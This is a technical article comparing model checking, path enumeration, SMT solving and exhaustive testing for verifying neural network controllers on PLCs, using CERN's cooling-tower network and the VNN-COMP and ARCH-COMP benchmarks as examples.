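# Choosing between model checking, enumeration, SMT solving and testing to verify neural networks in industrial control

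## Neural network controllers, the four methods and the criteria for comparing them

A programmable logic controller (PLC) is an industrial computer that reads sensors, runs a program and operates valves, motors and other equipment in a repeating cycle. PLCs control refineries, water works, power stations and railway signals. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, has more than 3,000 of them, as Fernández Adiego notes in *Formal verification of critical PLC programs and neural network controllers at CERN*. Their programs mostly consist of explicit rules and simple feedback formulas, but engineers have begun to try neural networks in the same role. A neural network is a function with many numerical parameters, which a training procedure fits to data. Nobody can tell how a network will behave by reading its parameters, so engineers need another way to show that it meets the safety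 requirements before it takes over part of a plant.

The four main ways to verify a neural network controller are model checking its code, enumerating the network's linear pieces with a dedicated verifier, SMT solving, and testing. In *Verification of neural networks meets PLC code* (2023), Lopez-Miguel, Fernández Adiego and colleagues tried all four on a single network, a controller for the cooling towers of CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC). Their paper is still the direct comparison to start from, and the cooling tower is the running example below.

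### What a PLC does in one cycle

*ESBMC-PLC+* (Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior, 2026) describes the cycle. The PLC first copies all sensor readings into memory at once. It then runs the program from beginning to end on this copy, which stays fixed during the run, and writes the results to a second area of memory. Next it sends those results to the equipment. Finally it handles network traffic, resets a timer called the watchdog, and starts again. A cycle typically takes between 1 and 100 milliseconds. If one overruns, the watchdog puts the PLC into a fault mode, as *SoK* (2024), a survey of PLC security, explains. A control program therefore has to be fast enough even in its slowest cycle.

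The frozen copy also makes verification easier. Because the inputs cannot change while the program runs, one cycle amounts to a mathematical function from sensor readings and stored values to commands and new stored values. A program that stores nothing between cycles computes the same function of the sensor readings every time.

### What a ReLU network computes

A feedforward network is a program of that memoryless kind. Its inputs pass through a series of layers and nothing flows back. Each neuron multiplies the values of the previous layer by fixed weights, adds up the products, adds a constant (the bias) and applies an activation function to the sum. For a whole layer i, with weight matrix W_i and bias vector b_i, this reads

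z_i = ReLU(W_i z_(i−1) + b_i), where ReLU(z) = max(0, z).

ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. The last layer usually omits it or uses another function. In PLC code, a layer consists of two nested loops around a multiplication and an addition, plus a call to the MAX function. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues show one that takes seven lines.

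A ReLU is active when its input is positive and inactive otherwise. For a fixed set of active ReLUs, the network only multiplies by constants and adds, so it is a linear formula. The network as a whole is therefore piecewise linear, meaning that its input space divides into regions with one linear formula in each.

The smallest useful example has one input and two neurons. Let x lie in [−1, 1], and let

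h1 = ReLU(x), h2 = ReLU(−x), y = h1 + h2.

This network must satisfy y ≤ 1. Unlike the cooling-tower network, it is small enough to work through by hand with each method.

### Why engineers train networks to imitate another controller

The cooling-tower network was meant to replace model predictive control (MPC). At each sampling instant, an MPC controller uses a mathematical model of the plant to predict how it will respond to possible commands over a limited horizon. The controller searches for the sequence of commands that minimises an objective, such as energy use, while keeping the plant within its limits. It applies the first command in that sequence, then repeats the process at the next instant with new measurements.

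That is a lot of computation for a PLC, so approximate MPC does most of it in advance. Engineers run the MPC controller offline on many plant states, record its outputs, and train a network to reproduce them. The PLC then runs only the network, and a small network needs little more than a few hundred multiplications.

A neural network can run much faster than the MPC controller it approximates. *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026), hereafter *Certified Neural Approximation*, reports that an MPC controller for a simulated chemical reactor took 20.73 milliseconds on average and 85.79 at worst, while the network took 0.59 and 1.85 on the same hardware. In *Learning-based Approximate Model Predictive Control for an Impact Wrench Tool* (2025), the exact MPC consistently missed the deadline set by the tool's one-millisecond control cycle, while the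 network ran in real time.

Whether MPC is too demanding for an industrial controller depends on the plant. *Retrofitting centralized air compressor stations with end-use-aware predictive set-pressure control* (2026) describes a nonlinear MPC that ran on an industrial controller with 16 MB of program memory and 16 MB of data memory. Each computation took about 1.1 seconds on average and at most 1.4, far longer than a typical PLC cycle but acceptable for that application. Capping the solver at three iterations bounded the computation time in advance. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues cite memory and computing demands as the reason for replacing MPC at the cooling towers, but they don't report how long it takes to run on a PLC. Water temperature changes slowly, so I think the need for a network there is plausible but not demonstrated.

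A network trained to imitate an MPC controller can violate the plant's limits. The MPC controller checks those limits every time it computes a command, whereas the network only approximates commands that respected them. In *Stability Certification for Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026), adding a correction step after the network substantially improved how well the controller kept to its constraints. The reactor network, by contrast, broke no limit in 16,000 simulated evaluations. That is encouraging, but it doesn't guarantee that the network respects the limits in the states between those the simulation visited.

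### The cooling towers and their network

Six cooling plants around the LHC, each with two to six towers, release the accelerator's heat into the air. Hot water enters a tower at the top and falls through spray nozzles, air enters at the bottom, and the cooled water collects in a basin that the towers share. A tower has three modes: ventilation, in which a fan drives air through the falling water; showering, in which the fan stays off and natural draught cools the water; and bypass, in which the water skips the sprays. The controller has to keep the outlet water within strict temperature limits using as little energy as possible, so it must choose the mode and fan speed together. Ghawash, Hovd and Schofield designed a model predictive controller (MPC) for this task in *Model Predictive Control of Induced Draft Cooling Towers*.

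The network that was to replace it has three inputs: the water's supply temperature, its outlet temperature, and the wet-bulb temperature of the air, the lowest temperature that evaporation can reach. It has four hidden layers of eight neurons each. Its outputs are the fan speed and three scores, one for each mode. A softmax function turns the scores into positive shares that add up to one, and the mode with the largest share is selected. CERN's engineers trained the network in Keras, a Python library, and translated it automatically into the programming language of a Siemens S7-1200 PLC.

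Lopez-Miguel and colleagues called this network preliminary, and it did not control a real tower. Fink and Fernández Adiego (2023) wrote in their slides, *Functional Safety, Formal methods and Neural Networks at BE-ICS*, that it was not yet deployed. Later CERN publications report no change. A 2025 review by Fink, Adiego and colleagues, *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN*, lists the tower only as a use case. Schofield (2025), in *Model Predictive Control for Industrial Control Systems at CERN*, described MPC itself as not yet widely adopted there. The closest successor is an internship project on heating and ventilation, reported in *A Deep Learning Approach to HVAC Control Systems* (Hovaldt Højrup, 2026). Hovaldt Højrup cut computing time about 460-fold with a network that imitates MPC, and tested it in simulation.

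Meanwhile, the cooling towers got a better conventional controller. *Controls Optimization for Energy Efficient Cooling and Ventilation at CERN*, by Monteiro, Bunijevac and colleagues, reports that the new controller was extended to all six plants in 2020 and more than halved their electricity use during LHC runs, mainly by running more fans at lower speeds. A neural network would now have to outperform this controller by enough to justify the extra work of making its safety case.

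### Properties, counterexamples and proofs

Verification starts from a property, a precise statement about the program. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard form of a property for a network f, which is that for every input x in a set X, the output f(x) lies in a set Y. In the two-neuron example, X is the interval [−1, 1] and Y is the set of all numbers up to 1. For the cooling tower, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues wrote six properties. One is that the fan runs at 60 to 100 per cent of full speed in ventilation mode.

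A counterexample is an input in X whose output lies outside Y. A single counterexample refutes the property, and an engineer can replay it on the controller. For properties that span several cycles, the counterexample is a sequence of inputs.

A method is sound if it never reports a property as proved when the property is false. It is complete if, given enough time, it always either proves the property or finds a counterexample. Many sound methods are incomplete because they save time by overestimating the range of possible outputs. Suppose the fan speed stays between 62 and 98 per cent, but the method can only prove that it stays between 55 and 100. The requirement of at least 60 per cent holds, but the method returns "unknown". An unsound method is worse than an incomplete one because its users can mistake an error for a proof.

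### The four methods

Model checking works on the controller's code. PLCverif, an open-source tool from CERN, converts the PLC program into a graph of program steps for a model checker such as CBMC. CBMC lets the inputs take any value in their ranges, unrolls the program's loops a fixed number of times, and searches for a run that violates the property. If it unrolls two PLC cycles, the result covers only those two cycles. Dantas and colleagues use a different checker, ESBMC, which can also prove properties for all future cycles. PLCverif has a track record on conventional code. *Formal Verification of PLCs as a Service* (2025), by Lopez-Miguel, Fernández Adiego and colleagues, describes its use on a system that keeps people out of radiation areas at the GSI accelerator centre in Germany, which had too many possible configurations to test exhaustively.

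A network verifier checks the network without the surrounding PLC program. It takes the network in ONNX format and the property in VNN-LIB format. The CERN study used nnenum, an open-source verifier for ReLU networks. Nnenum passes the whole input set through the network layer by layer. Where a ReLU could be either active or inactive, it can split the set and follow both parts.

A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, such as Microsoft's Z3, decides whether any values make a logical formula over numbers true. The engineer writes the network as equations, then adds the permitted input range and the negation of the property. If the solver finds values that satisfy all of these, they form a counterexample. If it shows that none exist, the property holds. A model checker may use a similar solver internally, but it derives the formula from the code, so the engineer doesn't have to write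 it.

Testing runs the network on concrete inputs and checks each output. When the inputs are few and coarse enough, exhaustive testing can cover every possible input value and show whether the property holds for all of them. Testing only a sample can find failures but cannot prove that there are none. Falsification has the same limit, though it steers the search towards likely counterexamples.

Path enumeration, the method nnenum uses, goes through the combinations of active and inactive ReLUs that some input can produce, whereas exhaustive testing goes through the input values. The two-neuron network has four conceivable ReLU combinations, and 21 input values if its input moves in steps of 0.1. The cooling tower network's 32 hidden ReLUs allow at most 2^32 combinations, about 4.3 billion, but its three inputs can reach only a small fraction of them. A finer temperature step multiplies only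 the number of input values, and another layer of neurons multiplies only the number of ReLU combinations.

### Five questions to ask of a method

Lopez-Miguel and colleagues rated the methods on five criteria. Performance, scalability and expressiveness determine whether an engineer gets an answer at all, while type match and plug-and-play determine how closely that answer applies to the program on the PLC.

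- Performance: how long does the method take on this network and this property? In the CERN study the times ran from under a second to more than an hour and a half.
- Scalability: how does the cost grow with the problem? It matters what is growing. Fernández Adiego points out that four true-or-false inputs have 16 combinations and four 16-bit integers about 1.8 × 10^19, which rules out exhaustive testing however small the network. Other methods cope with wide input ranges but slow down as neurons are added.
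- Expressiveness: which requirements can the engineer state? Some tools handle only limits on a network's outputs. Others can relate the mode to the fan speed, or one cycle to the next. Fink and colleagues separate static properties, which concern a single pass through the network, from temporal ones, which follow the plant's response over time.
- Type match: does the tool calculate with the same kinds of numbers as the PLC? A PLC rounds its floating-point results at every step. A proof over exact real numbers concerns an idealised network, and if the margin is thin, rounding can push the real one across the limit. Liu and colleagues leave floating-point effects out of their survey, so "sound" there refers to the idealised network.
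- Plug-and-play: does the tool accept the existing PLC program, or does somebody have to translate it first? Manual translation costs time, and a mistake in it means that the proof is about a different controller.

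## Writing requirements a tool can check

A verification tool checks the formula it is given, whether or not that formula matches what the plant needs. If the two differ, a proof doesn't show that the network meets the plant's needs, a counterexample may not be a real fault, and the tool's output doesn't reveal the mismatch. The six properties that Lopez-Miguel and colleagues wrote for the cooling-tower network show how easily this happens. Their paper prints both the requirements in words and the code meant to express them, so readers can compare the two.

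### The six cooling-tower properties

Let x be the three temperatures the network takes as input, and X the set of permitted combinations. Let v(x) be the fan speed as a fraction of full speed, m(x) the selected mode, and q_i(x) the softmax share of mode i.

| Property | Plain requirement | Formula | Concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mode reachability | Some readings select each mode | For each mode i, there is an x in X with m(x) = i | One run |
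| Fan-speed reachability | Some readings produce a speed in each range R (0–20, 20–60, 60–80 and 80–100%) | For each R, there is an x in X with v(x) in R | One run |
| Fan-speed constraint | In ventilation mode, the fan runs at 60–100% | For all x in X: if m(x) = ventilation, then 0.6 ≤ v(x) ≤ 1 | One run |
| Monotonicity | If the tower is in ventilation mode and all temperatures rise, it stays there | For all x, x′ in X: if m(x) = ventilation and x′ ≥ x in every component, then m(x′) = ventilation | Two runs |
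| Softmax overflow | No mode has a negative share | For all x in X and every i: q_i(x) ≥ 0 | One run, in the PLC's own arithmetic |
| Robustness | A slight change in the readings does not change the mode | For all x, x′ in X: if no component differs by more than ε, then m(x) = m(x′) | Two runs, which CERN took from successive PLC cycles |

The two reachability properties state that something can happen. Because verification tools prove that something never happens, the engineer gives the tool the opposite claim, for instance that no input selects bypass mode, and hopes for a counterexample. Fink and colleagues do this for the fan speed by letting Y contain every output whose speed lies outside the range. If the tool proves that claim, the network can never run the fan at a speed in that range.

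A reachability property is useful only with the expected answer written next to it, because whether the fan should be able to reach a speed range depends on the range. The fan should run at 60 per cent or more in ventilation mode and stay off in showering mode, so a speed of 40 per cent looks wrong in both. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues give no expected answer for any range, and they report the four checks as a single row with a note that counterexamples were found.

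The choice of the input set X is also part of the requirement. The CERN team let the first temperature vary from 20.0 to 25.0 degrees in steps of 0.1. A proof over that range does not cover a reading of 25.1 degrees, or a reading of zero from a broken sensor.

Monotonicity and robustness requirements compare two runs of the network. The network stores nothing between cycles, so two successive PLC cycles are equivalent to two separate runs, and a model checker can obtain both by unrolling the cycle twice.

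No useful controller can satisfy robustness everywhere. If the readings move from values that select showering to values that select ventilation, changing one temperature at a time by a tenth of a degree, the mode has to change at some step. That step violates the property for any ε of a tenth or more, so every network that passes mode reachability fails robustness. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues sensibly use the counterexamples to map the borders between modes, but a pass-or-fail requirement needs a narrower property. One option is to fix an operating point c, well inside a mode's region, and require the same mode for all readings close to c. This version needs only one run, since m(c) is a known constant.

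### How a requirement gets lost in the code

The CERN team wrote the properties as assertions so that PLCverif could check them. An assertion is a condition that must hold whenever the program reaches it. Several assertions printed in the paper do not express the intended requirement.

The fan-speed constraint appears, with the variable name shortened, as

`max_mode=0 AND (speed>1 OR speed<0.6)`

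This assertion describes the forbidden situation but lacks the NOT that most of the other assertions put in front of such a description. As printed, it fails when the fan runs at the correct 80 per cent in ventilation mode, and it holds only when the fan speed is wrong. The same line would be right in a VNN-LIB file or an SMT formula, because both describe the counterexample that the tool should look for. Anyone who moves a property between tools has to add or remove a negation, which is easy to forget.

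The constraint and the reachability assertion also use different units for the speed. The constraint compares it with 0.6 and 1, while the assertion compares the same variable with 0 and 20. If the variable is a fraction, every normal speed falls in the "0 to 20" range, and a tool would prove that the fan never reaches the higher ranges. If it is a percentage, any ventilation speed above 1 per cent breaks the constraint.

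The monotonicity assertion requires mode 2 whenever the three temperatures exceed fixed thresholds of 23.6, 23.0 and 14.1 degrees, but it does not compare two runs. If mode 2 is ventilation and the network selects it exactly at those thresholds, the assertion is one consequence of monotonicity. A failure would then disprove monotonicity, but a pass would leave every other starting point unchecked. However, the fan-speed constraint treats mode 0 as ventilation. The paper usually lists the modes as ventilation, showering and bypass. If the numbering follows that order, mode 2 is bypass, and the assertion would require warm water to skip the sprays.

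The robustness assertion, `NOT (max_mode_prev_cycle!=max_mode)`, compares the current mode with the previous cycle's mode without requiring the two cycles' readings to be close. It therefore holds only if the network selects the same mode for all inputs, which contradicts mode reachability. It also needs an exception for the first cycle, when there is no previous mode to compare.

The softmax assertion matches its formula but can miss the fault it is meant to catch. It checks whether any share is negative. In standard 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, the exponential of a score above about 88.7 is too large to represent and becomes infinity. Dividing infinity by infinity gives "not a number", and every less-than comparison with that value is false, so the check passes. This was the only one of the six properties for which the study found no counterexample, and that result is weaker evidence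 against overflow than it appears. Requiring each share to lie between 0 and 1 would catch both negative shares and "not a number" values.

These faults are in the printed listing and do not show that the experiments went wrong. The code is in TU Wien's research data repository, and anyone who wants to reuse the assertions should compare that version with the formulas. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues replayed a counterexample to the fan-speed constraint in Siemens's PLC simulator, and it exposed a real fault in the network, which suggests that the check they ran included the NOT that the listing omits. They probably did use the threshold test for monotonicity, because they report a monotonicity result from nnenum, which could handle a query about a single run but which they could not use for robustness.

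Corrected conditions could look like this, if ventilation is mode 0 and the speed is a fraction:

```
ventilation reachable:  NOT (max_mode = 0)
speed 0-20% reachable:  NOT (speed >= 0.0 AND speed < 0.2)
fan-speed constraint:   max_mode != 0 OR (speed >= 0.6 AND speed <= 1.0)
monotonicity:           first_cycle OR mode_prev != 0
                        OR in0 < in0_prev OR in1 < in1_prev OR in2 < in2_prev
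                        OR max_mode = 0
softmax range:          q0 >= 0.0 AND q0 <= 1.0      (same for q1 and q2)
robustness near c:      ABS(in0 - c0) > 0.2 OR ABS(in1 - c1) > 0.2
                        OR ABS(in2 - c2) > 0.2 OR max_mode = mode_c
```

The reachability conditions should fail, and the others should hold. Names ending in `_prev` are values saved at the end of the previous cycle, and `mode_c` is the mode the network selects at c. The 0.2 degrees is only an example; sensor accuracy would be a sensible basis for the real figure.

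Two easy checks would have caught most of the mistakes. The first is to evaluate each assertion by hand on one state that should pass and one that should fail. Trying ventilation at 80 and 40 per cent is enough to reveal the missing NOT. The second is to look for pairs of properties that no network could satisfy together, such as mode reachability and robustness as printed.

### What VNN-LIB can now express

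Lopez-Miguel and colleagues rated nnenum's expressiveness as low. Of the six properties, they could check only the two reachability properties and the threshold test with it. The tool accepted only networks with one output, so the team split the network into a mode part and a fan-speed part, and no query could then relate the mode to the fan speed. The property format, VNN-LIB 1.0, also limited what they could check.

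*VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) lists four shortcomings of the earlier version of VNN-LIB. It had no formal grammar, so tools accepted incompatible variants. It covered only one network with one input and one output, each of which could be an array of numbers. It had no way to declare number types. It also had no formal semantics, meaning no precise rule for turning a query into a mathematical problem.

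Users got round these limits by changing the network. To compare two runs, they merged two copies into one ONNX file. The verifier then worked on a file that nobody would deploy, and it could not reuse its results for one copy on the other. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes further cases from the field's annual competition. The designers of one benchmark needed a limit on the output that depended on the input, so they added a connection that carried the input to the output. Another team built sines and cosines into a power-grid network because the language had none.

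Version 2.0 removes most of the need for this. A query can declare several networks, each with several inputs and outputs, and can refer to values in hidden layers. The keyword `equal-to` marks a second run of the same network. `isomorphic-to` marks a network with the same structure but different weights, such as a retrained version. Monotonicity for the mode part of the cooling-tower network comes out as follows, leaving aside the version line and the temperature ranges:

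```
(declare-network before
  (declare-input  X float32 [3])
  (declare-output S float32 [3]))
(declare-network after
  (equal-to before)
  (declare-input  Z float32 [3])
  (declare-output R float32 [3]))

(assert (and (>= Z[0] X[0]) (>= Z[1] X[1]) (>= Z[2] X[2])))
(assert (and (> S[0] S[1]) (> S[0] S[2])))
(assert (or  (> R[1] R[0]) (> R[2] R[0])))
```

X and Z are the temperatures in the two runs, and S and R are the mode scores before the softmax, with ventilation's score first. The assertions describe a counterexample in which no temperature falls from the first run to the second, ventilation has the highest score in the first run, and another mode scores higher than ventilation in the second. If no values satisfy all three assertions, the network is monotonic in the required sense.

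Small details, such as the choice between > and ≥, still matter in this language. The two-neuron network from the previous section computes y = |x|, so y ≤ 1 holds on [−1, 1], but with no margin. The correct query, y > 1, has no solution on this interval. If the engineer writes y ≥ 1 instead, x = 1 is a solution, and the tool reports a violation that doesn't exist.

The 2026 competition included monotonicity queries on ACAS Xu, a family of networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 neurons, five inputs and five outputs. The benchmark was available only in VNN-LIB 2.0 and allowed roughly 100 seconds for each of its 50 queries. Four tools found counterexamples to all 50, and CORA, a verifier from the Technical University of Munich, found 47. Network verifiers can therefore now accept a two-run property directly and refute it quickly on networks far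 larger than CERN's. Since none of the 50 properties was true, the benchmark doesn't show whether verifiers can prove monotonicity. The evidence on proving properties is more encouraging in a companion benchmark that compares isomorphic ACAS Xu networks, where the verifier α,β-CROWN proved 46 of the 50 properties and refuted the other four.

A query that declares the type `float32` applies to the network as it runs in 32-bit arithmetic. The special type `real` lets the tool treat the network as if it computed with exact real numbers, even though the answer may then be wrong for the deployed version. Roy and colleagues included it because many existing verifiers work that way. Declaring `real` makes the assumption visible, but it doesn't make a tool sound for floating-point numbers.

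Results on another new benchmark, which uses nonlinear constraints for an adaptive cruise controller, show why the assumption matters. α,β-CROWN settled all 50 queries, with 34 proofs and 16 counterexamples, but two other tools each reported 17 counterexamples, so at least one query received opposite answers. No tool lost points for this disagreement, because the organisers do not penalise a counterexample that misses an output limit by at most 0.0001. An engineer with a safety margin that small should be wary of the proof.

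"Nonlinear" here means only that queries can multiply variables together, as well as add and subtract them. The grammar has no exponential, so a softmax has to be part of the network file. The overflow property makes sense only with a floating-point type, because it is trivially true over the real numbers.

The 2023 judgement of low expressiveness no longer holds for properties of the network alone. VNN-LIB 2.0 can state the fan-speed constraint, monotonicity and robustness without any change to the network. VNN-LIB 1.0 could also have expressed the fan-speed constraint if the team had joined the speed and the three mode scores into one output array of four numbers. The judgement still applies to some tools. Ladner and colleagues report that developers used the 1.0 files instead when their tools did not support a construct, and nnenum did not take part in the monotonicity benchmark. It also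 applies to the rest of the PLC program, because timers, interlocks and stored values lie outside the network file.

### Properties of the network and the plant together

The cooling-tower controller exists to keep the outlet water within its temperature limits, and none of the six properties mentions whether it does. They couldn't, because the answer depends on how the water responds to the fan. In the notation of Fink and colleagues, the plant's state changes according to

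x_(t+1) = g(x_t, u_t), with u_t = f(x_t),

where f is the network, u_t its command and g a model of the plant. A requirement such as "the temperature never leaves its limits" then concerns a trace, the whole sequence of states x_0, x_1, x_2 and so on.

Checking the two-neuron network without the plant it controls is not enough. Suppose the plant's next state is x − 0.5y and the state must stay within [−1, 1]. The network still satisfies y ≤ 1. From a positive state, y = x, so the state halves at every step. From a negative state, y = −x, so the state grows by half at every step until it leaves the limits.

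One way to analyse such a loop is k-step reachability. The tool starts with a set of initial states, computes every state the plant could reach after one step, and repeats this for k steps. From [−0.1, 0.1], the lowest reachable state after five steps is about −0.76, so the requirement holds for five steps. After six steps it is about −1.14, which violates the requirement, so a five-step proof would be correct but would miss the violation.

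Overestimation causes the opposite problem, in which a tool cannot prove a requirement that holds. Suppose the plant starts anywhere in [0, 1]. The true set after one step is [0, 0.5]. A tool that tracks only that x and y each lie between 0 and 1, and not that they are equal, obtains [−0.5, 1]. If it continues this way, its set after three steps is [−1.5, 1], which is too wide to prove the requirement, although the true set has shrunk to [0, 0.125]. Much of what closed-loop tools do is track how the network's input, its output and the plant's state depend on one another.

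A certificate avoids the long calculation. It is a function C of the state that marks a region, for example the states where C(x) ≤ 0, from which the plant cannot escape. Two conditions make it a proof of safety:

1. Constraint satisfaction: if C(x) ≤ 0, then x respects the plant's limits.
2. Forward invariance: if C(x) ≤ 0, then C(g(x, f(x))) ≤ 0.

If the plant starts in the region, the second condition keeps it there after one step, and so after every later step. The first condition guarantees that every state it reaches is safe. Both conditions concern a single step, so a network verifier can check them as ordinary input-output properties. Control engineers call such a function a barrier certificate.

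For the small example, C(x) = max(−x, x − 1) marks the region from 0 to 1, which lies within the limits. From any state x in this region, the next state is 0.5x, which lies between 0 and 0.5. Both conditions hold, so every trace that starts in the region is safe forever. The function |x| − 1 marks the region from −1 to 1 and fails, because −0.8 leads to −1.2, which is outside the region.

A certificate can fail even when the controller is safe. The region from 0.2 to 1 also fails, because 0.2 leads to 0.1, yet every trace that starts in the region is safe. The engineer has chosen the wrong region, and finding the right one is the hard part. Fink and colleagues call constructing valid certificates for large nonlinear networks an active research challenge.

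A Lyapunov function proves convergence in a similar way. It is positive everywhere except at the target state and decreases at every step. In the example, x itself is a Lyapunov function on the region from 0 to 1, because it halves at each step.

The cersyve benchmark in VNN-COMP checks constraint satisfaction and forward invariance in control tasks with two to six state variables. Its designers train a neural network as the certificate and combine it with the controller, the plant model and the constraints in a single ONNX file. The query covers a whole bounded state space, and its output part has two inequalities, one for each condition. Ladner and colleagues report that the 2026 competition used 12 such networks and that three tools settled all of them, with six proofs and six counterexamples.

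These proofs hold for the plant model in the file. In a related benchmark on Lyapunov stability, that model is itself a small ReLU network trained to approximate a quadrotor's motion, and the proof does not cover any error in the approximation. A cooling-tower certificate would have the same limitation, and it would also have to hold for all heat loads and weather that the specification allows. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues left closed-loop properties to future work.

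### What closed-loop tools can prove in 2026

A separate annual exercise, ARCH-COMP, covers neural networks connected to a plant. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) presents results from five tools on 12 benchmarks. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) presents results from four of those tools on the same benchmarks. The four solved nearly the same cases in both years, though JuliaReach became several times faster on some of them.

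| Benchmark | Controller | Control steps | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 5 layers of 20 neurons | 50 | Proved, 3.2 s | Proved, 2.9 s | Proved, 0.5 s |
| Unicycle robot | 1 layer of 500 neurons | 50 | Proved, 8.0 s | Proved, 10.5 s | Proved, 7.1 s |
| Quadrotor | 3 layers of 64 neurons | 50 | Proved, 33 s | Proved, 3,466 s | Unknown |
| Spacecraft docking | 2 layers of 256 neurons | 40 | Unknown | No result | Unknown |

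The unicycle controller is the one in this table most similar to CERN's cooling-tower network, because its designers trained it to imitate a model predictive controller. Its results suggest that the size of CERN's network would not be an obstacle. The ARCH-COMP networks have at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers, and CERN's has 32 neurons in four hidden layers.

The plant and the requirement are more likely to cause difficulty. Spacecraft docking has a simple plant and a modest network, but the formula relating its speed limit to the distance from the target contains a square root, and no tool has solved it. Balancing a pole on a cart requires a new command every 0.02 seconds, or 500 steps in ten seconds. CORA proved that case only with the range of each starting value cut to 40 per cent of its original size. Switching between modes also causes difficulty. The developers of CORA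 and JuliaReach had to write a special algorithm for an aircraft benchmark whose networks select one of nine advisories by score, much as the cooling tower selects its mode.

Whether a controller passes verification can depend on how the tool models the control cycle. Three tools modeled a single-pendulum controller that updates its command every 0.05 seconds and holds it in between, and proved that it meets the requirement. The fourth, immrax, can only model a controller that reacts continuously, and in its analysis the same controller fails the requirement. A PLC also holds its outputs until the next cycle, so a closed-loop proof for a PLC should model that hold.

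ARCH-COMP has no equivalent of VNN-LIB. Participants receive the requirements in a plain text file and the plant equations as program code, and each team translates them for its own tool. A team could repeat any of the mistakes in the cooling-tower assertions, and could also make mistakes in translating the plant model.

### Who writes the specification, and what the standards cover

Fink and colleagues draw on recent standards on AI and safety to describe a three-step process for turning a hazard into a formula. A functional safety engineer starts with a risk analysis and states the high-level requirement, for example that the cooling water must never endanger the equipment it serves. A control engineer turns this into a concrete specification, with a temperature range, the operating conditions and the time allowed for recovery. A formal methods expert then encodes the specification for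 a tool. The three usually have to repeat these steps several times, because each step raises questions that the previous one left open.

The cooling-tower assertions show what can go wrong at the last handover. "Slightly changed" is clear enough in conversation, but only the control engineer can say how many tenths of a degree it means. It therefore makes sense for the control engineer to review the finished formula as a list of example states that should pass and example states that should fail. Fink and colleagues would eventually like a toolset that safety and control engineers can use themselves, similar to FRET, a NASA tool for writing requirements.

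Formal standards offer only partial support. In their 2025 review, Fink and colleagues describe the position as follows:

- IEC 61511, the functional safety standard for the process industry, does not consider neural networks in safety instrumented systems, the separate systems that bring a plant to a safe state when something goes wrong.
- ISO/IEC TR 5469 addresses AI in functional safety. It is a technical report, a type of document that informs and sets no requirements.
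- ISO/IEC 24029 deals with the robustness of neural networks.
- ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI in road vehicles.

The last three recommend formal methods for high-risk systems, and an engineer in the process industry can borrow their approach to specification. None of them fills the gap in IEC 61511, so even a strong proof about a network does not give the network a recognised place in a safety instrumented system. It is more realistic to let the network run the plant in normal operation and leave protection to a conventional safety system that works without it.

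## Testing all inputs, sampling them and searching for failures

Testing is the easiest of the four methods to set up because it needs only a way to run the network and check each output. The engineer's method of choosing inputs determines what the tests establish.

### When exhaustive testing is a proof

Exhaustive testing proves a property of the deployed controller if three conditions hold:

- The inputs are discrete, so that only finitely many values can ever reach the network.
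- The test covers every combination of those values.
- The test runs the deployed code, or a simulation that reproduces its arithmetic exactly.

If the controller stores values between cycles, the test also has to cover every combination of stored values.

The two-neuron network, which computes y = |x|, shows why the first condition matters. Suppose y must be either 0 or at least 0.1. All 21 inputs from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.1 pass, but x = 0.05 gives y = 0.05 and fails. If the program rounds x to the nearest tenth first, the network never receives 0.05, and the 21 tests prove that it meets the requirement.

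The cooling-tower program takes each temperature as a whole number of tenths of a degree and divides it by 10. Within the permitted ranges, the three temperatures have 51, 41 and 131 possible values, which gives 273,921 combinations. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues tested every combination against every property in a single run of 288 seconds, whereas model checking took more than an hour for some individual properties. Exhaustive testing also returns every counterexample, so the engineer can see whether a fault affects one isolated combination or a whole region of operation.

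The CERN test did not meet the third condition. According to the study's published code, *Verification of a neural network controller encoded on a PLC program* (2023), the tests ran in a Python notebook, separate from the PLC program. Such a test can miss, for example, an error in how the PLC program divides the reading by 10. In Python, 236/10 is 23.6, but in the standard PLC languages, dividing one integer by another drops the fraction and gives 23, unless the programmer first converts the reading to a real number. The printed PLC code shows no such conversion. If the compiled program dropped the fraction, the network would receive only whole degrees, and the Python test would not reveal it.

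Running the tests on the PLC itself would remove this doubt. At one input per 10-millisecond cycle, all 273,921 would take about 46 minutes.

Exhaustive testing can also check properties that compare two runs, if the engineer stores the outputs in a table. Checking monotonicity takes only three comparisons per input, rather than a comparison of all of the roughly 75 billion pairs of inputs. For each input where the network selects ventilation, the engineer checks that it still does so at the three neighbouring inputs that are one step warmer in one temperature. If the network passes all these checks, it also keeps selecting ventilation when the temperatures rise by any number of steps.

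### What the 288 seconds measured

Testing each combination of input values took about 1.05 milliseconds (288 s / 273,921). At that rate, adding a fourth input with 51 values would raise the total to 4.1 hours. Keeping three inputs but reducing the step from 0.1 to 0.01 degrees would give 501 × 401 × 1,301 combinations, about 261 million, and take 3.2 days.

The network itself needs very little of that millisecond. With three inputs, four layers of eight neurons and four outputs, one pass takes

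3×8 + 3×(8×8) + 8×4 = 248 multiplications,

about as many additions, 32 ReLUs and a softmax over three scores. That is fewer than 1,000 basic operations. The test computer ran at 4 GHz, so at one operation per clock tick they would take about a quarter of a microsecond. The measured time is more than 4,000 times as long. Almost all of it therefore went on the Python test harness, meaning the code that prepares each input, calls the network and checks the result.

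A compiled test loop could plausibly handle one input per microsecond, which still allows four times the estimated arithmetic. The difference is large:

| Inputs to cover | Combinations | At 1.05 ms each | At 1 µs each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three temperatures, steps of 0.1 | 273,921 | 4.8 minutes | 0.3 seconds |
| The same plus a fourth input with 51 values | 13,969,971 | 4.1 hours | 14 seconds |
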